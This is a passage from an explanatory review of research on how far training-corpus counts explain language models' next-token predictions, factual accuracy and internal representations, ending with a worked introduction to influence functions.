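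Most of the worst matches are in rare contexts, mainly because the counts there are poor estimates. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so the counts give a probability of 1 to the word that followed it, although many others could have. The model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, which is more sensible but puts its prediction at almost the maximum distance from the counts.

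That explanation doesn't apply to contexts that occur at least 10,000 times. Among these, Izzo found that the model did worse the more uncertain the next token was. For the largest model, the rank correlation between the entropy of the shares and the distance was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. For example, the Java fragment "@Expose private String", which comes just before a variable name, occurs 14,151 times, but the distance is 0.79. If the occurrences were independent and the possible names about equally common, chance variation in the counts would account for a distance of only about 0.06.

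Izzo calls this failure surprising and notes that it was milder for longer contexts, perhaps because a transformer can express more distributions when it has more text to work with. The failure may also arise because the model rarely had to predict from the fragment alone. Each prediction in training uses everything since the start of the window, and a given string starts a window only about once in 2,049 occurrences. The model would have seen "@Expose private String" without preceding text about seven times. The rest of the time, it could also use the code above, which often reveals the variable's name. To match the corpus shares, the model would have to average over all the programs in which the fragment appears, which it rarely had to do in training.

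Strictly, then, the lowest training loss comes from matching counts taken only at the starts of windows. Izzo tested these too, and the models matched them less closely than they matched counts from the whole corpus. Izzo had expected the opposite, but the whole-corpus counts are less noisy because they use about 2,000 times as many occurrences. Counts taken one token or 1,024 tokens after the start of each window fitted the models as well as counts from the start itself. The models had learned to treat a phrase much the same wherever it occurred in a window, although the loss didn't directly require this.

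Izzo also tested whether the mismatches come from a limit in the transformer's last layer. This layer converts a few thousand numbers into probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, so it can't produce every possible set of distributions. Izzo fitted a table with the same restriction directly to the corpus shares, and it came much closer to them than any of the trained models. The last layer doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though the table had to fit only about 84,000 contexts, while a real model makes some 300 billion predictions in training.

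Chance is also part of the explanation. Izzo compared models of the same size trained on the same corpus, but in a different order and from different starting parameters. Two runs of the smallest model differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus shares. For each of the two larger models, the runs were closer to each other than to the shares. Larger models therefore seem to converge, as Nardo's argument predicts, but on something other than the table of counts.

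The checkpoints also contain a real counterpart to Greenblatt's imaginary model that writes "Xf". At isolated points in training, the 410-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models put their next-token probability on a single meaningless token for many short contexts, then recovered. Izzo warns that average loss can hide such episodes because short contexts make up so little of the training data.

All these models are small by current standards, and the two largest Pythia models started training with incorrectly set parameters. Izzo also studied only base models, one token at a time. Small differences in token probabilities can add up over a long answer, so even a close match on single tokens wouldn't guarantee that someone could forecast a paragraph.

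### Shorter contexts and looser matches

Izzo asks whether a model's predictions match how often each token follows one exact context in the corpus. An earlier paper, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), compares a model's prediction with those of many counting rules. Each rule keeps some of the preceding tokens, ignores others, and treats others as wildcards. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, and another counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

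For each context, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. That rule and the model had the same most likely token in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and in 68% of cases on Wikipedia. The main model had 160 million parameters.

These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, one will often match. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description and not an explanation, since an explanation would let someone say in advance which rule applies. Nguyen also compared five training runs that differed only in the order of the data. A simple rule usually described the prediction well where the runs agreed, even if the context was rare, but no single rule could fit all the runs where they disagreed. Agreement between runs may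 therefore be a better sign than frequency that a prediction has an identifiable basis in the corpus.

Liu and colleagues, who built infini-gram, instead used one fixed rule and tested it on human-written text. The rule drops tokens from the front of the context until the rest occurs somewhere in the corpus, then gives each possible next token a probability equal to how often it follows that remaining text, as a share of all the text's occurrences. For example, the three-sentence corpus doesn't contain "Dana picked a number and the number was". Without "Dana", the phrase occurs twice, followed once by "seven" and once by "four", so the rule gives each word a probability of one half.

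With 360 billion tokens of the Pile as its corpus, this rule gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens in held-out documents. A rule limited to five-token phrases did so for 29%. Accuracy rose above 75% when the longest match was at least 15 tokens. It was also 75% when the corpus contained only one continuation, which was true for more than half the tokens.

The rule is good at completing words and phrases that have already begun. After "educated at Tr", it supplies the rest of "Trinity College", but it is poor at producing the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing the fact. This limits what the 47% shows, since many of the correct predictions are the later parts of words and stock phrases. The counts still contain information missing from large models' predictions. When Llama 2, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, gave the correct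 token a very low probability, the counting rule was right more than 20% of the time. Mixing the two sets of probabilities predicted text better than the model alone.

The highest figure comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They took more than 110,000 words in natural sentences that were absent from the models' training data, and recorded the log-probability that each of 1,418 checkpoints gave to the word that actually came next. Three simple measures accounted for up to 98% of the variance in these values:

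- the word's overall frequency in the corpus
- its probability given the few words before it, estimated from n-gram counts
- how similar its meaning is to the average meaning of the preceding words

The checkpoints came from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three different architectures (transformer, Mamba and RWKV). The pattern of learning was similar in all of them, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the details of the transformer.

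But 98% is the highest figure across all the checkpoints, not a typical one for finished models. Michaelov and colleagues also found that correlations with the shortest n-grams fell later in training, and fell further in larger models. The third measure is based on word vectors trained separately on Wikipedia or Common Crawl, not on counts from the model's own corpus.

An estimate that truly explains 98% of the variance in log-probabilities can still produce wrong forecasts. Much of that variance comes from the large gap between obviously likely and obviously unlikely words. Suppose the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3. With 2% of the variance unexplained, the typical error is √0.02 × 3, or about 0.42. The estimated probability is then typically off by a factor of about 1.5, which is enough to reverse the order of two plausible next words.

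### Why the figures differ

It would be a mistake to read 20%, 47%, 79% and 98% as rival estimates of the same quantity.

| Study | What it compares | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izzo | All the model's probabilities with the shares after the exact context | Contexts from the corpus, balanced by length and frequency | Almost perfect match for 20% |
| Nguyen | The model's most likely token with that of the best of many rules | Children's stories and Wikipedia | Same token for 79% and 68% |
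| Liu and colleagues | The shares after the longest matching context with what a person wrote | Documents held back from the corpus | Correct for 47% |
| Michaelov and colleagues | The model's log-probability for the actual next word with three measures | Sentences absent from the corpus | Up to 98% of the variance |

The example with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 shows that one prediction can pass some of these tests and fail others. The model gives "seven" 0.6 and "four" 0.35, a distance of 0.1, so Izzo wouldn't count it among the almost perfect matches. Nguyen would count it as agreement, because "seven" comes first in both distributions. If the writer chose "four", both the counts and the model would be wrong by the standard of Liu and colleagues. Michaelov and colleagues would compare the log-probabilities for "four", which are −1.05 in the model and −1.20 in the counts, and find them close.

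Together, the studies support a limited version of the data view. Corpus counts are a good guide to which words a small base model will give high probability in ordinary text, and a very good guide where the corpus repeats itself. None of the studies shows that a single counting rule, chosen in advance, reproduces a model's full distribution on new text.

### Questions with no exact match

Even phrases of a few words are often missing from a training corpus. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched RedPajama, a corpus they put at 1.3 trillion tokens, for phrases from three sets of questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general knowledge questions, and CoQA contains questions from conversations about a passage. The table shows the percentage of phrases that never occur in the corpus.

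| Question set | Three tokens | Four tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3.3 | 15.0 | 32.0 |
| NQ-Open | 4.8 | 21.1 | 44.4 |
| CoQA | 1.6 | 9.4 | 24.8 |

A 12-token question contains eight overlapping five-token phrases. At NQ-Open's rate, three or four of them would be missing on average. The missing phrases needn't be obscure. One is "asked king to send him", which is unusual mainly because it leaves out the word before "king".

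The exact-context distribution that Izzo studied is therefore undefined for a large share of ordinary questions, so a forecaster has to fall back on shorter or similar contexts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models must combine familiar pieces in new ways much more often than people assume. Their counts support this if "familiar" means an exact string of tokens, but the counts don't show that the questions are new in meaning, because a search for exact phrases misses rewordings.

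A larger corpus would fill some of these gaps, but the number of possible phrases grows so fast with length that no corpus could contain them all. Izzo left missing contexts out of the analysis because the training loss doesn't determine which shorter context to use instead.

### What the published losses show

Nardo's limit argument is that a falling loss brings models closer to the process that generated the text, so it doesn't depend on exact matches. Until recently, outsiders could hardly check how far the leading models' losses had fallen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published losses for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki calls them log-perplexities, which is another name for cross-entropy loss.

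overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token 37% on a geometric average, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, soon published an analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain that the figures cover 13 models and measure loss on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

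gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the change happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

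If the figures are comparable, they support the first half of the limit argument. The loss is H(p) + D(p‖q), and H(p), the entropy of the code, is the same for every model on the same text. The whole fall of 0.23 from GPT-3.5 must therefore come from D(p‖q), the model's distance from the process that produced the code. We can't tell from the figures how close the newest models are to the limit, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. The remaining 0.76 could be mostly real uncertainty or mostly room for improvement. But the models of early 2026 can't have been near the limit, because the loss fell so much afterwards.

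OpenAI measured the loss on text outside the corpus. A model that copied the corpus shares exactly would give zero probability to any continuation the corpus lacked, and one such token makes the average loss infinite. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with infini-gram, and could calculate a loss only after mixing its counts with a neural model's probabilities. To predict new code well, a model has to generalise beyond the counts. OpenAI's figures are therefore better evidence for Nardo's advice to study the world than for the idea that a table of counts would explain the model.

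Pretraining loss also doesn't determine what an assistant can do. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that it measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, although the two have correlated surprisingly well. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

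In November 2026, Ivanov tried to measure this gap for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among base models with the same loss, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure this holds for closed models, but if it does, someone who knew only the base model's loss would miss about half the progress.

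### What convergence would mean for new text

Models that reached the limit would all give the same probabilities on new OpenAI code, whatever their design, because they would all give exactly the right ones. Small models already show some agreement of this kind. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step on, the log-probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93 on sentences that none of them had seen. This agreement doesn't show that the models were close to the limit, because they could share the same errors.

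Convergence would imply much less about text that the process rarely produces. A perfect score on OpenAI's code doesn't directly constrain how a model continues a poem or answers a patient's question. A low average loss can also hide changes within the same kind of text, because a rare skill, like the rare fault in Greenblatt's example, could change the loss far too little to show at two decimal places.

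The data may also determine more than anyone can work out from them. Every sufficiently good model of a corpus might give the same answer to some new question. The data would then explain the answer in the sense that a different model design would not have changed it. But the corpus has no count for a question that nobody had asked, so an investigator would still have to work out how the models generalised to it.

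## Whether word and entity counts cause what a model gets right and wrong

The second disputed question is whether frequent mentions of a topic in the corpus cause a model to do well on it. The answer matters to developers who want to fix the model's errors. If a model gets questions about Luxembourg wrong because the corpus seldom mentions the country, adding text about it should help, but more text may change nothing if the questions are hard for some other reason.

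### The early correlations

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on multiplication questions such as 24 times 18. They also counted how often each number appears in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J had many chances to learn about them.

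Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and the difficulty of the arithmetic could also explain the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. Small and round numbers such as 2 and 10 are common in text and also easy to multiply by. The gap almost vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each factual quiz question. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, because in a check of 300 documents, only 33%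 contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would still do better when the decoded message is likely text, because pretraining rewards them for predicting likely text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this on o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages correctly but only 47% of the least likely ones. Likely messages aren't inherently easier to decode, so difficulty is a less plausible explanation for this result than for the arithmetic one. But the likelihood of a whole message depends on much more than word counts.

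### Whether the effect persists

Training for reasoning weakened part of the effect. Older models did much worse on rare versions of a task, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms and 100% on ordinary ones, though it produced far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. An accuracy gap reappeared when they made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

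For facts, the effect is still large in small open models. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested several on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about rarely mentioned subjects. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 13.9% of all the questions correctly, but 74% of those whose subject and answer often occur together in the training data. The models they trained themselves scored up to 7.4% overall and 66% on the frequent pairs. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rarely mentioned facts have persisted even as larger models improved on average.

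The evidence on the leading commercial models is less direct, because outsiders can't count anything in their corpora. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described one of two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled out the other. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases when they had only the two names to choose from. The models often got the deciding fact right when asked about it separately.

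Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequent associations. For example, given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, a model may choose Einstein over Fermi because text so often links Einstein with that theory. Their mathematical model assumes that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two candidates, the prompt's other details don't change the candidates' relative weights. This assumption makes frequency decide the answer. The errors fit this explanation, but they also fit others, such as poor handling of the word "not".

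### What else frequent facts have in common

Models may do better on frequent facts because those facts are easier. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by measuring how well people answered questions from another set, Natural Questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this shows only that rare facts aren't harder to look up, and they might still be harder to learn.

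Facts that appear often in training data also tend to be well known. Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts across five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, although different teams had collected the corpora in different ways. Counts from a corpus that a model never saw would therefore predict its successes nearly as well as counts from its own. A high count may mostly indicate that people discuss something a lot, which could bring many other advantages, such as clearer explanations.

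A model can even use a bad method and still often answer correctly. Chan and colleagues found that countries mentioned more often tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model that always picks the more familiar country will therefore often be right about which is larger, without knowing the area of either.

The wording of mentions varies too, and ordinary search tools miss many of the variants. Gottesman and colleagues built a 3.6-billion-token corpus from English Wikipedia in which software linked each mention to the person, place or thing it refers to. The links cover indirect mentions, so a search for the Buffalo Bills also finds passages that call them "the team". The researchers then trained 12 models on this corpus alone.

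The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the count for either one alone or the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. This favours exposure in the text over fame as the explanation. But exposure didn't fully explain what the model knew. Between checkpoints, the largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts that had occurred more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had occurred ten times or fewer. Among the frequent facts, the ones it got right had a somewhat larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using phrases like "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names and retraining to test whether the wording causes the difference.

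Counts also predicted how easily a prompt could override a fact. Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome", and then had the model complete a sentence about the same fact. The model was most likely to give the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in the training data.

### Matching the corpus to the test

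None of these comparisons changes the corpus. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on samples of four corpora and measured how closely each corpus matched the vocabulary of a test. If Q(w) is the share of word w in the test and P(w) its share in the corpus, their measure is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Unigram cross-entropy (UCE) measures how closely the words in a test match the word frequencies in a corpus, with lower values meaning a better match. Suppose a test contains only the words "plant" and "water", in equal numbers. If each makes up one word in 1,024 of the corpus, the UCE is 10 bits. If "plant" instead makes up one in 4,096, the UCE rises to 11 bits.

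Corpora with a lower UCE produced more accurate models on all ten benchmarks compared. UCE also correctly predicted the cases where C4 would beat FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which are newer and have better reputations. C4 matched the vocabulary of two common-sense tests more closely, and models trained on it did better on those tests.

Because the four corpora differ in many other ways, Kim and colleagues then varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM's documents by how much each one improved the match with seven benchmarks, kept the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with every cut, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of UCE. Accuracy on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection showed no such trend. Leaked test questions explain little of the gain.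 When Kim and colleagues first removed documents that shared 13-word sequences with the tests, a gain of 4.1 points fell only to 3.4.

This is good causal evidence that the selection of documents matters, but weaker evidence about word counts, because a document with the vocabulary of a school science test probably also explains some school science. The measure also failed to rank the corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the differences persist after post-training. Isolating the effect of counts would require changing how often names occur and as little else as possible.

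### Changing how often countries occur

Chan and colleagues came closer to this. They trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens, mostly natural text from OLMo 2's corpus. Models of this size don't learn to compare countries from natural text alone, so the researchers mixed in synthetic sentences that state which of two countries is larger.

At each checkpoint, they asked about every pair of countries in both orders and fitted a formula to the model's choices:

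P(picks the first) = σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many times the two countries' names have appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are the countries' areas, and σ converts any number into a probability. The constant b captures a preference for whichever country comes first or last in the question. The researchers left out one term at a time and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices. The term whose removal worsened the predictions most showed which strategy was dominant.

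At first, the models picked the country with more mentions. This tendency was strongest at step 200 of 7,560 and had faded by step 1,000. Their later choices depended on how much of the training text consisted of comparison sentences.

| Share of comparison sentences | Picks the more frequent country | Picks by position in the question | Picks the larger country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | early | until the end | never |
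| 0.01% | early | until the end | never |
| 0.1% | early | briefly | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | early | no such phase | within the first 1,000 steps |

In a separate run, Chan and colleagues left a fifth of the country pairs out of the synthetic sentences. The model learned to compare the missing pairs about as well as the others, so it did more in the last phase than memorise those sentences.

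They tested the role of frequency by changing how often each country was mentioned. In the ordinary mix, the most frequent country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the least frequent. They cut this ratio to 11 by choosing different passages and comparison sentences. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison earlier and relied on it more. The result was similar for comparisons of countries' wealth instead of their areas.

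The researchers had to change the text's topics to even out the mentions, for instance by replacing passages on American politics with passages on fruit in Madagascar. The change in topics could have affected how quickly the models learned to compare areas. It is less likely to explain why they stopped favouring familiar countries, so the link between uneven counts and the frequency phase is the more secure of the two findings.

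The same phases appear in OLMo 2 models trained without synthetic sentences. Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, including the release years of films and the endowments of universities, and asked each question in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". At the first public checkpoint, frequency was the strongest predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, so the model favored the more familiar name even where that name was usually wrong.

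When comparing the areas of countries, the OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters never got past the position phase. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. By the end of pretraining, the largest model was right 84.5% of the time. No one has retrained models this large with altered counts, so the causal evidence comes only from small models.

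These results also limit what a count can explain. After 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the second name in 72.5% of the pairs, whichever order the names were in. If the person it wrongly chose was also the more famous one, an investigator could plausibly attribute the error to fame, but would usually be wrong. Frequency remained relevant late in training, though, when the small models were still more accurate if the larger country was also mentioned more often.

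### Rewriting part of a training run

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for experiments on natural text. It requires a model with public checkpoints and a record of the order of its training data. The investigator picks test questions that the model learned to answer between two checkpoints, then searches the training data from that interval for documents that might have taught it the answers. The investigator replaces those documents and repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the other documents.

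This takes far less compute than training from scratch. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated 500 training steps of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 150 steps of the seven-billion-parameter one. Even exact repeats produced slightly different models, which they attribute to how the work is split across processors, so they ran each version five times.

They first applied the recipe to simple facts, such as that iOS is a product of Apple. A fact counted as learned once the model ranked the right answer first and kept ranking it first at later checkpoints. In one version, they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a targeted fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents). In a broader version, they replaced every document that mentioned either one (17.3% to 43.7%).

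Removing the co-occurrences lowered accuracy on the targeted facts, so they were part of the cause. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer for that type of fact. If the model had learned these facts only from the co-occurrences in that stretch, accuracy should have fallen to the baseline. It did fall to the baseline when the researchers removed all mentions of either name. Accuracy on facts they hadn't targeted barely changed in either version.

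There are several possible reasons why the model still learned many facts without the co-occurrences:

- It may have read about the same pair before the stretch began, and needed only a little more training to give the right answer.
- It may have connected separate documents. One might place the town of Puerto Maldonado in the Madre de Dios region, and another might place that region in Peru.
- It may have learned from names that it represents in a similar way.

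The experiment can't separate these possibilities. The harsher version can't either, because replacing up to 44% of the documents removes much more than the relevant facts.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the reverse. They moved documents with the co-occurrences for facts the model would learn in the next stretch to earlier in training. The model learned many, but not all, of those facts sooner.

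Many exam questions have no obvious pair of names to search for. For these, the researchers found the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question with BM25, the word-matching formula that several of the search tools use. The table shows accuracy on the targeted questions before and after the researchers replaced those documents. OpenBookQA and SciQ are tests of school science.

| Benchmark | Model size | Original documents | Best matches replaced | Baseline |
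|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case but never to the baseline. Many of the matched documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the search probably missed some of the documents the model learned the answers from. Documents chosen by a neural network that compares meanings had less effect than those chosen by BM25.

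An earlier experiment by Kandpal and colleagues avoids the problem of previous exposure. They deleted from C4 the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the original model seldom got those right. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop.

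Together, these experiments show that mentions in the training data cause models to learn facts, at least for models with up to seven billion parameters. They don't support a simple rule for predicting the probability of a correct answer from the number of co-occurrences. Adding documents that state a rare fact is therefore a reasonable way to teach it to a model, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how many documents are needed.

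### Counts and the inside of the network

Corpus counts may also predict how a network stores what it knows. Partway through its layers, a model represents "Miles Davis" as a list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, one simple formula converts the list for any subject into the list from which the network produces the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the list for the musician and o is the list for the instrument. The table of numbers W and the list b are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues tested how well such formulas match the network's computation. For example, they used the formula to change the representation of Miles Davis and checked whether the model then output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument.

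The success rate of these alterations correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and answer co-occur in training. It correlated less strongly with the separate counts for subjects (0.66) and answers (0.59). The formula worked almost perfectly once the pairs for a given kind of fact had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B, regardless of how far training had progressed when they reached that number.

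The relationship is strong enough that researchers can use a model to roughly estimate counts in its training data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a second formula to OLMo and used it to estimate, from GPT-J's internal representations, how often various answers occur in the Pile. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy. Outsiders could use this method to learn something about a secret corpus, though individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana is mentioned 27,094 times in the Pile, but the estimate was 5,826 when the researchers started from Prince William and 131 when they started from Prince Harry.

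All of this evidence is correlational, and a network can store facts in ways other than the simple formula. OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, even though stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average and the alterations worked in only 44% of cases.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape of some representations from the counts. Inside many language models, the months of the year lie on a circle in calendar order. The derivation begins with word embeddings, simpler models that learn one list of numbers for each word from co-occurrence counts alone. These models approximately reproduce the main patterns in a table with the entries

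Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance.

In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. December goes with January about as strongly as June goes with July. Each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is therefore the row above it, shifted by one place. The main patterns in any table of this kind are waves. Apart from a constant, the strongest patterns here rise and fall once a year, and they come as a pair, a cosine and a sine. Month number t therefore has the coordinates

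(a cos(2πt/12), a sin(2πt/12))

where the counts determine a. These 12 points form a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so a similar calculation gives an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and also in large language models.

They then deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the table, and the word embeddings still formed a circle. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the remaining counts are enough to put the months in order. Counts for words with no connection to the seasons, such as the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", were not enough.

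This may explain the results of Nadkarni and colleagues. When they removed the documents that mentioned both iOS and Apple, thousands of other word pairs could still have linked the two. A model unaffected by the removal of one count may therefore still depend on counts, but on many more than the investigator removed.

The proof covers word embeddings, but for language models there is only a good match between the predicted and observed shapes. Language models can also use context to tell a word's meanings apart, which a fixed table of word embeddings can't do. For example, "May" is both a month and a common verb. When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle of months becomes rounder from one layer to the next.

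Training data and the network's mechanism give compatible explanations of how a model arranges what it knows. The network arranges the months in a circle because how often two months co-occur in the corpus depends on the distance between them. The two kinds of explanation still compete over what the network does with this arrangement. To work out which month comes five months after November, the network has to move around the circle in some way. Several different computations could do that equally well, and the co-occurrence counts don't determine which one it uses.

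## Whether reasoning and in-context learning can be traced to training documents

The third disputed question is whether we can trace a model's abilities to particular documents. A document can contribute to a skill such as solving equations without sharing a name or phrase with the model's answer, so OLMoTrace would not find it. Researchers instead use the trained model to estimate which documents contributed.

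### Estimating the effect of one document

The best-known way to trace a model's output to training documents is with influence functions, a technique from statistics. They estimate how the output would change if a given document had slightly more weight in training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

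Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. Suppose we give one document, z, a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes the document. Let f be the log-probability of the answer we want to explain. The document's influence is the rate at which f changes as ε moves away from zero:

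influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss on the document rises as each parameter increases. Training on the document moves the parameters in the direction opposite to this gradient. ∇f is the same kind of list for the answer. Multiplying the two lists would show whether the document pushes the parameters towards making the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, accounts for the rest of the corpus by measuring how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Its inverse therefore shrinks the estimated change in directions where moving the parameters would worsen many other predictions, and enlarges it in directions where moving them would affect little else.

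A model with a single parameter is enough to show the calculation. After "number was", let it give "seven" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and "four" the rest. In the three-sentence corpus, "seven" follows twice and "four" once, so training sets p to 2/3. What would one more "four" do? The gradient of the loss on "four" is p = 2/3, the Hessian is p(1 − p) = 2/9, and the gradient of log p is 1 − p = 1/3. The influence on "seven" is

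−(1/3) × (9/2) × (2/3) = −1

With ε = 1/3, the log-probability of "seven" should fall by 1/3, which takes p from 0.67 to 0.48. The true value is 0.5, because "seven" would follow two times out of four. The estimate is a little off because adding a fourth occurrence is a big change to a corpus with only three.

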